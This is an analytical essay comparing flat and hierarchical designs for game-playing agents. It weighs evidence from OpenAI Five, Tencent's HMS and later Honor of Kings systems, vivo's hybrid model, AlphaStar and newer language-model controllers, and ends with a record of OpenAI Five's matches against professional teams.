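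OpenAI's main evidence was the system's improvement between August 2018, when it lost at The International, and April 2019. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version. OpenAI attributed this to eight times as much training computation, most of it from training for longer. But OpenAI had also doubled the size of the LSTM and added new observations in the meantime.

The result refutes the claim that a network needs a strategy layer to learn strategy at this level. OpenAI never trained a hierarchical version for comparison, so we don't know whether a strategy layer would have helped. Scale was enough because OpenAI could simulate 45,000 years of play, but a hierarchical model might have needed less.

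Scale is not always enough, either. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained simulated robots on up to a billion recorded steps. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all four tasks, and larger networks did not fix this. Errors in the value function built up as estimates passed back from step to step. Shortening this chain helped, either by adding up rewards over many steps before relying on an estimate or by having a higher-level policy set subgoals. Only methods that did both made real progress on every task. Their agents learned from fixed recordings and got almost no intermediate reward, whereas OpenAI Five could correct its estimates in new games every day. Even so, the study is a good reason not to generalize from Dota 2 to every long task. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, very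 long tasks will probably need flexible hierarchies for assigning credit.

### Strategic knowledge that OpenAI supplied

OpenAI's account in terms of scale also leaves out the help its staff gave by adding rewards for towers and barracks. These rewards steered the agent toward objectives worth pursuing and shortened the delay between an action and its reward. An attack that takes three minutes earns its first reward as soon as the tower begins to lose health, so training never had to connect the decision to attack with a victory half an hour later.

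The lane assignments went further, because heroes were penalized for leaving their assigned lanes. The network received the assignments in its observations, so for part of each training game it chose commands under a macro decision made outside the network. The lower level of a hierarchical model works in much the same way, except that here the decision was random.

The assignments made little difference when Berner and colleagues tested them, so they apparently weren't essential. If they had been, their use would be a serious objection to calling the strategy learned. The test covered only early training, but that is when heroes would most need help to discover that spreading out is useful.

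No similar test exists for the tower rewards alone. The closest is the agent that OpenAI rewarded only for winning. It must have learned without tower rewards that buildings matter, since a team cannot win without destroying them, but its play remained far below the level at which OpenAI Five traded lanes with professionals.

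## Tencent's model with an explicit strategy layer

OpenAI taught OpenAI Five what it knew about strategy mainly through rewards. Wu and colleagues at Tencent instead gave their network a strategy layer that predicts where on the map each hero should go. They presented their Hierarchical Macro Strategy model (HMS) for Honor of Kings in December 2018, after OpenAI Five lost at The International that August and before it beat OG the following April.

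### The criticism of OpenAI Five

Wu and colleagues considered OpenAI Five's team fights and coordination at The International comparable to those of top professional teams, and they attributed its defeats to weak macro strategy. They thought that learning strategy from micro-level actions and rewards alone may be too difficult. They estimate that a match of Honor of Kings involves about 1,500 actions with ten options each, which makes $10^{1500}$ possible sequences, compared with about $10^{360}$ in Go. To make the problem manageable, they built knowledge of the game into the model.

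Computing's *OpenAI Five bots fall to professional Dota 2 players* quotes Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Falmouth, who had a similar impression of the defeats. He found the bots very good from moment to moment but apparently "bad at macro-level decisions". OpenAI wrote that its system lost the first game to "high-level strategic pushes", but concluded that the system needed more training, fewer scripts and bug fixes.

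The two losses don't show which explanation is right, because a network that hasn't trained for long enough will lose in much the same way as one that can never learn strategy from single commands. OpenAI Five later beat OG, still without a strategy layer, which supports OpenAI's explanation. That win came three months before the paper by Wu and colleagues appeared in conference proceedings in July 2019.

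Wu and colleagues also objected that each of OpenAI Five's agents acts without knowing its allies' strategic decisions. This is literally true, because the agents had no output for such decisions and so had none to share. The pooling step that OpenAI had added by August 2018 did not change this. But five copies of one network with nearly the same observations can learn to predict what the others will do, which makes the objection weaker than it sounds.

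Wu and colleagues at Tencent trained their model to imitate recordings of good players instead of adding a strategy layer to OpenAI's reinforcement learning. They chose imitation because, in reinforcement learning, a strategic decision earns a reward only if the heroes can carry it out. A decision to besiege a tower looks bad if the heroes keep dying on the way there. Recordings of good players avoid this problem because they show sensible decisions carried out competently.

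They also rejected two older approaches. One was the influence map, in which programmers write equations for how strongly each unit affects the ground around it, then combine these into a score for every location. Programmers typically have to set thousands of numbers in these equations by hand. The other approach, a planning program that searches through possible tasks and subtasks, was too slow for a full match.

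### Where to go and what to take

The strategy layer of HMS receives a coarse picture of the map and a list of facts about the match. The picture is a grid of 12 by 12 cells with 85 features, including the position and health of every unit. The list has 181 entries, such as the heroes' roles, gold and levels and how far the match has progressed. From these the network makes two predictions:

- The *attention layer* predicts which of 144 regions of the map the hero should go to. The regions are the same 12 by 12 cells.
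- The *phase layer* predicts which of 14 major resources comes next. These are towers, the base and powerful neutral monsters such as the baron and the dragon.

The map is 130,000 pixels wide and a hero is about 1,000, so each region is roughly 11 heroes across. The attention layer can therefore pick out a stretch of a lane or a patch of jungle, but not the exact spot where the hero should stand.

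Wu and colleagues describe the process as a chain in which the model recognises the phase of the match, predicts a region and then acts. They took this order from the way experienced players think. In the network itself, the two predictions run side by side. They share their early layers, and training minimises the sum of their errors with equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{attention}} + L_{\text{phase}}$$

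Only the attention layer's result goes to the part of the model that issues commands. The phase layer affects play indirectly, because the shared layers have to extract information useful for both predictions.

The result reaches the micro model as an embedding, a list of numbers used as an extra input. The embedding does not rule out any command, so if it points to the top lane and an enemy attacks on the way, the micro model can still cast a spell or retreat. This micro model was the near-copy of OpenAI's June 2018 network, but it too learned from recordings.

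### Labelling a recorded match

To train the two layers, Wu and colleagues needed to know where the players in the recordings had intended to go, which the recordings did not include. They assumed that a player's destination is the place of their next attack, since otherwise the player would not have spent time there. They divided each recording into sessions that each end with an attack, and gave every frame in a session the region of that attack as its attention label. The phase label follows the same rule but counts only attacks on the 14 major resources.

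In one of their examples, a player kills two neutral creeps in the jungle and several creeps in the bottom lane before attacking the bottom outer tower. The table shows how the rule would label this stretch of play, with made-up times and region numbers:

| Time | Attack that ends the session | Attention label | Phase label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00–3:08 | First neutral creep | 116 (jungle) | Bottom outer tower |
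| 3:08–3:15 | Second neutral creep | 117 (jungle) | Bottom outer tower |
| 3:15–3:27 | Lane creeps | 141 (bottom lane) | Bottom outer tower |
| 3:27–3:40 | The tower | 142 (bottom lane) | Bottom outer tower |

At 3:20, as the player walks out of the jungle, the correct predictions are region 141 and the bottom outer tower. The attention label changes with every target, while the phase label stays the same for the whole manoeuvre. Wu and colleagues left creeps and enemy heroes off the list of major resources because players usually attack them to take something bigger.

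The rule sometimes mislabels a player's intention. If the player had run into an enemy hero at 3:20 and exchanged a few blows, the place of this accidental fight would have become the label for the preceding frames. For this reason, *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a later Tencent paper, counted only places with continuous attacks. The rule also has no label for waiting in ambush or retreating to safety, because neither is an attack.

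A more serious problem is that much of what the explicit strategy layer in HMS predicts is quite short-term. Ye and colleagues found that attacks in Honor of Kings are about 6.5 seconds apart on average. If the sessions in HMS were similar, its attention layer usually predicted where a hero would be within the next few seconds, whereas macro strategy plays out over minutes. The phase layer predicts further ahead, but the micro model never receives its prediction.

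### Imitated communication

The recordings also do not contain what teammates communicated to each other. To compensate, Wu and colleagues gave each agent the true attention labels of its four allies as inputs during training. These labels are the regions where those players attacked next. They do not exist during a live match, so the program uses the allies' predicted regions instead.

This information makes the division of the map much easier to learn. In one opening that HMS learned, the mage Diaochan goes to the middle lane and the assassin Hanxin to the jungle on the left. Arthur and Houyi guard the jungle at the bottom, and Miyamoto Musashi guards the outer tower at the top. If the agent controlling Musashi receives the other four heroes' destinations, it can learn that the top tower is the one place without a defender.

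However, an agent trained this way may learn to rely too much on its allies' destinations. The training labels are always correct, though some depend on events that no teammate could have foreseen, such as a chance encounter a few seconds later, while predictions in a live match are often wrong. The five predictions also depend on one another, and Wu and colleagues do not explain which comes first.

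### Matches against human teams

Wu and colleagues collected about 300,000 recorded matches from competitions and training in the game's King Professional League. They trained on 250 million instances from these recordings, or about 830 per match. Training HMS took about 12 hours on eight GPUs.

At 20 minutes a match, the recordings amount to about 11 years of play, compared with 45,000 years for OpenAI Five. HMS needed far less because it did not have to discover strategies by trial and error.

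For the main test, Wu and colleagues invited 250 human teams whose average rank put them in the top 1% of players. HMS's side of the draft followed simple rules, and the game limited HMS to roughly the human rate of commands. HMS won 48% of the 250 games. (Their table gives 48.3%, which is not a whole number of wins, so the true count must have been 120 or 121.) The 95% interval runs from about 42% to 55%, so HMS and its opponents were about equally strong.

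HMS killed 22.6 enemy heroes per game and lost 26.3 of its own, but the two sides were nearly level in gold and towers destroyed. In the first ten minutes, HMS destroyed 2.5 more towers than its opponents on average. It later lost this lead, which Wu and colleagues attribute to weaker team fighting. They conclude that its macro strategy was arguably close to or better than that of the human teams. This is plausible, although an early lead in towers also depends on how well the heroes fight in the lanes.

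The same researchers saw nearly the opposite strengths in OpenAI Five, which they thought fought well but planned badly. The two systems issued commands through almost the same kind of network, so the difference probably comes from how they learned. OpenAI Five learned to fight through its own practice, while HMS only copied how other players fought.

OpenAI Five had reached roughly the same level as HMS six months earlier without a strategy layer, so the result doesn't suggest that HMS was the stronger player. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that its system had won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team in the 99th percentile of Dota 2 players. Those games had heavy restrictions, and percentiles in the two games are not exactly comparable.

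### Removing parts of the model

Wu and colleagues also trained versions of HMS with one part missing and had the full model play 40 games against each of them. Forty games leave a good deal to chance. If the full model wins a fraction $p$ of them, a rough 95% interval for its true win rate is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{40}}$$

For $p = 0.75$ this gives $0.75 \pm 0.134$. The table shows all three results and the average number of towers each side destroyed.

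| Part removed | Wins for the full model | Win rate | Rough 95% interval | Towers, full against reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy layer | 30 of 40 | 75% | 61.6–88.4% | 6.1 to 3.2 |
| Phase layer | 26 of 40 | 65% | 50.2–79.8% | 6.7 to 5.4 |
| Communication | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 47.5–77.5% | 6.2 to 5.3 |

Only the interval for the strategy layer clearly excludes an even match. The interval for the phase layer barely excludes 50%, and the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 49.5% to 77.9%. Two equally strong sides would produce a result at least as lopsided as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, so Wu and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the phase layer improved the model "significantly". The interval for communication includes an even match.

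Other observations make it more likely that both the phase layer and communication were useful. The full model killed 0.71 barons per game, compared with 0.2 for the version without the phase layer. Its heroes were in position two minutes into the match, when the first baron appears, while those of the reduced version no longer timed this well. The phase labels cover the baron, so the layer should provide this kind of knowledge. Experts judged 83% of the full model's openings reasonable, compared with 22% without communication, though a good opening evidently did not decide every match.

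Wu and colleagues also plotted the phase layer's outputs. Those from the first ten minutes of a match formed one group and later ones another. The researchers take this as a sign that the layer distinguishes game phases, but the time period is one of the model's inputs, so the layer could have produced these groups without having learned anything about strategy.

Ye and colleagues later dropped both the phase layer and the explicit communication, and their system beat one based on HMS in 86 of 100 games. A strong imitation-learning system evidently doesn't need these two parts, but they may still have helped HMS, since Ye and colleagues also changed many other things.

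### What the test of the strategy layer showed

The 75% result is the main evidence for the claim that a model needs explicit strategy. According to Wu and colleagues, heroes without the strategy layer spent most of their time killing neutral creeps and nearby lane creeps, and paid little attention to teammates in trouble or to creep waves further away. They destroyed about half as many towers as the full model.

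This looks like the failure that the researchers had predicted for OpenAI Five. But the reduced model had learned its commands by imitation, which has particular difficulty with long journeys. When a player walks for 15 seconds to help a teammate, the recording contains a long series of almost identical move commands, and the network learns to predict each one separately. It receives no reward for arriving. If it turns aside towards a nearby creep, the training error includes only a few wrong directions among many right ones, even though the hero never reaches the teammate. Adding the destination as an input links all these commands to the same goal.

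OpenAI Five did not necessarily have this weakness, because its value function could credit the heroes for setting out towards a distant tower. It was already trading lanes and grouping up to attack towers in June 2018, well before the Tencent paper.

Removing the strategy layer also removed the region labels from training. These labels come from later in each recording, so they gave the full model information about the players' intentions that the reduced model did not receive. A stricter test would train the reduced model to predict the same regions without passing the predictions to its micro model. If it then played as well as the full model, the benefit would have come from the labels rather than the hierarchy.

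Ye and colleagues found a similar effect with more games. When they removed the macro-strategy task from their imitation model, the reduced version won 31 of 100 games against the full one, with an interval of 22% to 41%. This confirms that predicting destinations helps an imitation model, but it still doesn't show whether the gain came from the labels or the extra input, because the reduced version lost both.

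The experiment therefore does not test OpenAI Five. Such a test would require training two agents by self-play with the same amount of computation, one with a strategy layer and one without. Wu and colleagues suggested using HMS as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which would be a step toward this test. They also proposed adding planning, because supervised learning does not account for the rewards an action is likely to bring.

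### vivo's combination of imitation and reinforcement learning

Zhang, Li and colleagues at the phone maker vivo came closer to such a comparison. Their 2019 paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent MOBA Game*, used imitation for macro strategy and PPO, OpenAI's learning method, for micro control. They worked on the same game as Tencent, which they called King of Glory. *Learning Diverse Policies in MOBA Games via Macro-Goals* (2021) divides the work in the same way and gives a good reason for it: top players' matches contain varied, high-quality strategies but noisy micro-level play, so it makes sense to copy only the strategies.

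Zhang and colleagues criticised OpenAI Five for using so much computation, which they believed it had needed because it lacked macro strategy. They had very little computing power themselves, and no access to the game's internal data. Their system ran the game on mobile phones, ten for each agent, and used an object detector to find heroes, soldiers (the game's creeps) and towers on the screen. The detector's precision was about 91% for towers but only 62% to 65% for soldiers. Training took about seven days on a single GPU.

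An imitation model trained on expert play first selects a macro action, which can be attacking, moving, buying an item or improving a skill. The PPO policy then chooses among nine movement actions (eight directions and standing still) and seven attack actions. The program sets the probability of every action outside the chosen macro action to zero and rescales the others:

$$P'(a) = \frac{P(a)}{\sum_{b \in A} P(b)} \quad \text{for } a \in A$$

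where $A$ is the set of micro actions that the macro action allows. Suppose the policy gives 50% to attacking, 40% to moving left and 10% to moving up. If the macro action is "move", these become 0%, 80% and 20%. So the upper level in vivo's model has the final word, while the embedding in HMS only influences the choice.

The upper level also decides less than the one in HMS, which has 144 regions and 14 resources. Zhang and colleagues write that imitation determines where heroes go and when they attack or defend, but their four macro actions include no region or objective. A path-finding program steers heroes when they have to travel.

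In five-against-five matches, the agents trained against the game's built-in bots. They reached a 100% win rate against the bronze-level bots, but only about 40% against the gold-level ones. PPO without macro strategy won about 22% against gold. When the full model played a version without macro strategy, it won 82% of the games. The hierarchical model also did better in one-against-one matches. Over about 200 games at each of three levels, it won between 80% and 89%, while plain PPO won between 55% and 62%.

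A team that loses most of its games to the gold-level bots is much weaker than the human teams that HMS played, let alone the world champions. Zhang and colleagues credit Tencent's supervised model with a 100% win rate. They do not state how many five-against-five games are behind their percentages, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals for 40% and 22%.

Still, this comparison is more relevant to OpenAI Five than Tencent's test is, because both agents learned micro control by reinforcement learning. It suggests that human guidance about what to do next helps an agent that has only days to learn, but it provides little evidence about whether such guidance would help an agent with thousands of years of practice. The hierarchical model also had expert examples that plain PPO lacked, so the examples may have mattered more than the hierarchy.

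The complaint about how much computation OpenAI Five used might well be justified. To support it, Zhang and colleagues would have needed a hierarchical agent that played about as well with less computation, but theirs was still losing to the game's built-in bots.

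## Whether a separate strategy layer is needed

Tencent and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from systems that issued commands in almost the same way. The argument that Wu and colleagues make for a strategy layer has three steps:

1. Macro strategy is too hard to learn from micro-level actions and rewards alone.
2. OpenAI Five learned in this way, and it lost to professionals in August 2018 because its macro strategy was weak.
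3. A strong system therefore needs an explicit model of strategy.

OpenAI never answered this argument directly. Its own account of the win over OG amounts to this:

1. OpenAI Five had no strategy layer.
2. It beat the world champions.
3. The main change since its defeats was eight times as much training computation.
4. The problem therefore needed scale, not new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning.

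### Testing Tencent's argument

Wu and colleagues support their first step partly by citing the game's size. Besides the $10^{1500}$ sequences of actions, they estimate that Honor of Kings has $10^{20000}$ possible states, compared with $10^{170}$ in Go. Such counts are a poor measure of how hard strategy is to learn, because a learning program never goes through the possibilities one by one, and many of them differ in ways that don't matter. A strategy layer also doesn't shrink the count, because the micro model below it still chooses among the same commands. The layer can help only if it makes good play easier to find or learn, which has to be tested by experiment.

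The belief behind this step persisted after the 2018 debate. In a 2025 survey, Li and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning is less suitable for large-scale strategic decisions than for small tactical ones, because the problem is large and rewards are delayed. The survey also lists OpenAI Five among the field's landmark achievements.

The second step relies on two games that the bots lost. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* describes how both human teams took time during the matches to trap the bots in situations they could not escape. That fits Tencent's diagnosis of weak strategy, but a lack of experience would explain it equally well.

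The version that played in Vancouver was also a poor test of the whole approach. Less than a week earlier, OpenAI had moved to a new version of Dota 2, replaced the five couriers with one, and removed some inputs listed in its log as "cheating" observations. In the last few days, the team also made large, risky changes to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, hoping for a surprising improvement. Berner and colleagues list these learning-rate changes among their bloopers and conclude that human intuition under time pressure is a bad way to choose such settings. OpenAI did not blame the courier change for the defeats, and it never measured the effect of the other changes.

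Six weeks after losing at The International in August, the system won all three of its games against Team Lithium, a professional team, two of them with the line-ups from that event. These wins make it risky to treat the August defeats as the limit of what the method could achieve, though they don't measure how much the system improved, because Lithium was a different opponent.

Even if the first two steps were correct, the third would not follow, because they would show only that one system had failed without a strategy layer. OpenAI Five then beat OG without one, which disproved the claim that every such system must fail. A strategy layer might still bring a team to a given level of skill with much less computation.

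### What changed between August 2018 and April 2019

The first two steps of OpenAI's argument are correct, within the limits set by the scripts, the draft program and the small pool of heroes. The third is much weaker because so many things changed at once.

| | The International, August 2018 | Match against OG, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | About 100 petaflop/s-days | About 800 petaflop/s-days |
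| Simulated play | 10,000 years | 45,000 years |
| Parameters | 44 million | 159 million |
| Dota 2 version | 7.19 | 7.21d |
| Choice of heroes | Line-ups from a third party | Draft by OpenAI's search program |
| Training with a single courier | Less than a week | Almost eight months |
| Buying back dead heroes | Hand-written rule | Learned |

(The figure of 100 petaflop/s-days follows from dividing OpenAI's total of 800 by eight.)

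OpenAI also added inputs throughout the autumn and winter. The network began to receive the times at which Roshan, neutral creeps and other resources would appear, the shop's stock of certain items, line-of-sight information, and better data on area-effect spells. It could now use healing items on allies, and it encountered new items such as the Bottle. Any of these changes could have improved its strategy. For example, a team that knows when Roshan will return can plan to be there.

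The increase in computation also includes one of the other changes, the larger network. OpenAI wrote that after The International, training for longer was the only remaining way to increase scale. But simulated play grew by a factor of 4.5 while computation grew by a factor of 8, so each year of play took about 1.8 times as much computation on average. The larger network is the likely reason, since it needs more operations at every step. OpenAI's explanation therefore can't be used to separate longer training from the larger network.

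The April version's 99.9% win rate against the August version has a similar problem. OpenAI measured it under the April 2019 rules, which the August version had never trained on, and notes that this favours the April version.

Comparing the earlier versions with Rerun, the agent trained from scratch in the final environment, roughly separates some of these factors. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, only about one and a half times as much as the August version, yet it beat the April version almost every time. An agent that started with the final network, inputs and settings therefore didn't need most of the eightfold increase in compute. This suggests that the other changes mattered at least as much as the additional training.

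A cleaner test would have been to train the August system for eight times as long without changing anything else. OpenAI wanted to beat the world champions, so it had no reason to spend its budget on that test.

None of this rescues Tencent's conclusion, because none of the changes was a strategy layer.

### What follows for smaller budgets

Even Rerun took eight weeks on 512 GPUs for learning, another 512 for choosing commands and 51,200 CPUs for running the game. That is about 1.4 million GPU-hours, compared with 96 for Tencent's HMS.

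The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Rerun was far stronger than HMS, the GPUs were different, and HMS had recorded matches to copy. Still, a group with a hundredth of Rerun's compute can't infer from the win over OG that it should do without a strategy layer. The little evidence at that scale favors including one, since vivo's agents did much better with macro strategy than without it.

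The hand-written parts also limit what a smaller group can conclude. OpenAI scripted purchases and the order of spells, and the effects of these decisions may appear only much later in a match. A smaller group that wanted its network to learn them too would face a harder problem than OpenAI did, with less computation to solve it.

After The International, OpenAI spent several weeks training OpenAI Five with pools of up to 25 heroes. The system reached about the 95th percentile of human players with those heroes, but it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level by April. OpenAI suspected that the network was too small, that the larger pool needed better matchmaking, or that the new heroes needed more time. It did not mention the lack of a strategy layer, and it had not investigated the cause when it retired the system.

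### Later systems for Honor of Kings

Tencent's researchers solved much of the hero problem without a strategy layer. Their 2020 paper *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, again with Ye as lead author, describes a system that could play 40 heroes. Its network chooses what to do (such as moving, attacking or using a skill), whom to target, and how to do it (for example, in which direction to move). Like OpenAI Five, it issues micro-level commands, and no part of its output specifies a region or an objective.

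The researchers instead changed the training. They first trained separate "teacher" networks on fixed line-ups, so that each had only a few combinations of heroes to learn. They then trained one "student" network to reproduce the teachers' behaviour, and continued its training by self-play with random line-ups. The value function had several outputs for different groups of rewards, such as farming, fighting and destroying towers. Like OpenAI, they used a search program for the draft, but with 40 heroes it could no longer examine every line-up, so it examined a sample.

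The system won 40 of 42 matches against professional players (95.2%). The 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 84% to 99%. It also won 97.7% of 642,047 matches against the public.

This result is more direct evidence against Tencent's 2018 argument than OpenAI's win is, because it comes from the same company and the same game. It also weakens the objection that the flat design works only with a small pool of heroes. The paper shows that a strategy layer was unnecessary at this level, but the researchers did not train a hierarchical version with the same resources, so we don't know whether one would have helped.

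A year later, Gao and colleagues returned to a layered design in *Learning Diverse Policies in MOBA Games via Macro-Goals*, but with a different aim, to make play more varied. They wrote that existing systems had reached or passed human level but tended to play the same way every time. Their method extracts macro-goals from recordings of human matches and trains an upper network, the meta-controller, to predict them. During reinforcement learning, the program samples a goal from these predictions and guides the agent toward it. Because human players pursue different goals in the same situation, the agent can play that situation in several styles.

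Gao and colleagues report that their agents also beat the best earlier methods in tests covering 102 heroes. This is some of the best evidence that a strategy layer can add strength at a high level. However, the macro-goals introduce the layer and the human data into training together, so their effects are hard to separate. The natural comparison would be an agent with access to the recordings but no meta-controller.

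### Action designs in StarCraft II

StarCraft II looks like a harder case for micro-level control than Dota 2. One player directs a whole army and economy instead of one hero, and the buildings chosen in the first minutes can determine which units are available much later. Programs that play the game have divided strategy and control in several ways.

Peng Sun and colleagues at Tencent used learning only for their bot's strategic decisions. Their 2018 paper *TStarBots* describes a policy that chooses among 165 macro actions, such as constructing a particular building or attacking a particular area. Hand-written code then turns each choice into commands to individual units. This is nearly the reverse of OpenAI Five, in which the network controlled the heroes and scripts made some of the slower decisions.

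The design makes learning much easier because the policy can't waste time walking a builder in circles. But the hand-written code also limits how well the bot can fight. The bot beat the game's strongest built-in opponents, including levels that cheat by seeing the whole map or collecting extra resources. A second bot from the same paper, which used only hand-written rules, also beat them, so we can't tell from this test how much the learned strategy contributed.

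*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which issued commands directly. At each step, the network chose a type of action, the units to carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before acting again. This gave about $10^{26}$ possible actions per step. Berner and colleagues point out that the design had much in common with OpenAI Five's, including an LSTM for memory and an output that chooses each part of an action based on the parts already chosen. AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of players.

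It had no strategy layer, but it did receive strategic guidance. During training, its policy could depend on a summary $z$ of a human player's strategy, such as the order in which that player had constructed buildings:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, z)$$

A hierarchical model would choose its own goal $g_t$ and could change it during the match. In AlphaStar's training, $z$ came from a recorded human game and stayed fixed, and the agent earned extra reward for following it. OpenAI's random lane assignments were similar but contained no information about how people play.

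DeepMind used $z$ because self-play alone tended to miss useful strategies. An agent that never constructs an unusual building early on won't discover what the units from that building can do later. DeepMind used human recordings to solve this exploration problem.

AlphaStar therefore supports OpenAI's view that a strong system doesn't need a separate strategy layer. It doesn't support the broader idea that scale alone is enough, since AlphaStar also needed human games and a league of opponents. Its value function also received information hidden from the policy, a method that Berner and colleagues thought promising for Dota 2 but had not tried.

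### Exploration as the main benefit of hierarchy

Nachum, Tang and colleagues' 2019 paper *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* tested this question on tasks where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze or push blocks aside to reach a goal. Hierarchical methods do well on these tasks and standard ones usually fail. There are several possible reasons. An upper level that acts only every few steps shortens the chain between a decision and its reward. Goals may also be easier to learn than joint movements. An agent that pursues one goal for a while also travels further than one that changes direction at every step, so it sees more of the maze.

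To separate these explanations, the researchers trained a hierarchical agent and then trained an ordinary agent on the experience the hierarchical one had collected, so the ordinary agent never had to explore for itself. If the hierarchy made good behaviour easier to learn, the ordinary agent should have done much worse even with the same data. It did nearly as well, as long as its training added up rewards over several steps before relying on the value function.

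They then tried to get the exploration without the hierarchy. In one method, they trained several ordinary policies on the same task and switched between them at random every few steps. Each policy stayed in control long enough to take the robot somewhere new. This method was competitive with hierarchical learning. They concluded that most of the hierarchy's benefit on these tasks came from better exploration.

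This finding helps explain how OpenAI Five could manage without a strategy layer. Its random starting conditions, tower rewards and weakened Roshan provided some of the exploration benefits that Nachum and colleagues attribute to hierarchy. In June 2018 OpenAI named a reasonable way of exploring as a condition for success, though its later slogan about scale left this out.

Hierarchy helped systems that learn from fixed recordings, such as HMS and the robots that Park and colleagues trained. Better exploration can't explain these gains, because the systems never explored.

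A separate strategy layer is most useful when an agent imitates people, learns from a fixed set of recordings, or can't play enough games to find good strategies by itself, and none of these conditions applied to OpenAI Five.

### Slow models above fast controllers

Large language and vision models have revived the layered design, often because they generate output one token at a time and are too slow to issue several commands a second. They can still supply broad knowledge of games and reason about a situation.

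Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MOBA-VL*, built such a system for Honor of Kings. They trained MOBA-VL, a model with 9 billion parameters, mainly to commentate on matches. When commentating, it takes a median of 559 milliseconds to process each second of video, more than four times the interval between OpenAI Five's commands. To make it play, the researchers connected it to NitroGen, a smaller and faster model that produces button presses and joystick movements. MOBA-VL sends NitroGen information as latent tokens, which are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning in words. The two models run asynchronously, so NitroGen doesn't have to wait for MOBA-VL before every action.

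The researchers trained the system on human play and then let it control one hero, Daji, against the game's built-in bots. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, scored the first 130 seconds of play on six criteria. The table compares NitroGen alone, with the general-purpose model that MOBA-VL was made from, and with MOBA-VL itself.

| Criterion (0–100) | NitroGen alone | With Qwen3.5-9B | With MOBA-VL |
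|---|---|---|---|
| Buying equipment | 34 | 49 | 49 |
| Upgrading skills | 40 | 38 | 66 |
| Smooth control | 45 | 37 | 40 |
| Movement strategy | 24 | 28 | 31 |
| Timing of attacks | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Supporting teammates | 50 | 49 | 52 |
| Average | 37.2 | 39.3 | 45.5 |

Adding the general-purpose large model raised the average by only about 2 points, while adding MOBA-VL, which had learned from hundreds of hours of professional matches, raised it by about 8. Knowledge of the game evidently mattered more than the extra layer.

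Buying equipment and upgrading skills, which OpenAI left to fixed scripts, account for 41 of the 50 points that MOBA-VL added across the six criteria. Movement strategy, the criterion closest to macro strategy, rose by only 7 points, and control became slightly less smooth. Zhong and colleagues report no win rates, and 130 seconds is too short to judge a plan that takes minutes. Their results show that a slow model can inform a fast one, but they are weak evidence that the slow model supplies better strategy.

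It is also debatable whether MOBA-VL is a strategy layer. HMS predicted a region of the map, which anyone can read and check, but MOBA-VL's latent tokens may contain a plan, a description of the scene or only a better summary of the hero's equipment.

Tencent's *Think in Games* (2025) has the opposite strengths. It trains a language model to read a description of an Honor of Kings match and recommend one of 40 macro actions, such as pushing the top lane or taking the dragon. The model is rewarded when its recommendation matches what strong human players did. The best version, a 14-billion-parameter model, chose correctly 90.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The model also explains its choices in ordinary language, which could make it useful as a coach.

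However, the model only gives recommendations and doesn't control any heroes. Agreement with human players measures how well it imitates them, so it would score worse for recommending a strategy like OpenAI Five's early buybacks, which people rarely used. To find out whether the advice makes a team stronger, the researchers would have to connect the model to a good controller and measure how often the team wins with and without it.

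Game developers also use layers to keep control of how a character behaves. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two experiments at the publisher Electronic Arts. In the football game EA SPORTS FC 25, hand-written rules decide what kind of situation the goalkeeper is in, such as preparing for a shot or making a save. A small learned network controls only where the goalkeeper stands. In the shooting game Battlefield 6, hand-written planning gives a soldier a destination, and the researchers trained a network to move the soldier there.

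They write that developers often see systems trained entirely by reinforcement learning as a poor choice, even though superhuman agents are relatively easy to train. A designer wants a character who is believable and fun to play against, and must be able to correct one behaviour without disturbing the rest. The division also keeps training short and computation low. The goalkeeper's network has about 300,000 parameters, roughly one five-hundredth of OpenAI Five's, and takes 170 microseconds per decision, within a limit of 200. Full training takes about 12 hours, so a developer can run it overnight, and correcting a weakness that players have discovered takes two to four hours.

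The new goalkeeper made 10% more saves than the old one. The gain came from replacing the hand-written rules at the lower level with a learned controller, and the upper level did not change. Sestini and colleagues mention the gain only as a side note, because their main aim was a goalkeeper that moves more like a person.

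## What the matches against professionals show

In their abstract, Berner and colleagues conclude directly from the win over OG that self-play "can achieve superhuman performance on a difficult task". A superhuman Dota 2 player would have to win most of its games against the best human teams, at the game those teams normally play. Two games against one team are little evidence of that. OG had been champions since August 2018, but by April 2019 GosuGamers ranked them only about eleventh in the world. The two sides also played a restricted version of the game, and they saw and controlled it differently.

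OpenAI Five had played other professional teams before OG, though, and those matches make the evidence considerably stronger.

### The match record

The table shows OpenAI Five's games against strong human teams, as listed by Berner and colleagues. It leaves out four wins in June 2018 against OpenAI staff and members of an audience. In every game, both sides were limited to the heroes that OpenAI Five could play.

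| Date | Opponent | Result for OpenAI Five | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators (the Benchmark match) | 2 wins, 1 loss | Drafts in the two wins, audience's choice of heroes in the loss; a courier for every hero |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 win, 2 losses | Drafts; a courier for every hero |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, at The International | 1 loss | Line-ups set in advance |
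| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players, at The International | 1 loss | Line-ups set in advance |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 wins | Two games with line-ups from The International, one draft |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 wins | One game with a line-up from The International, one draft, two games with the same heroes on both sides |
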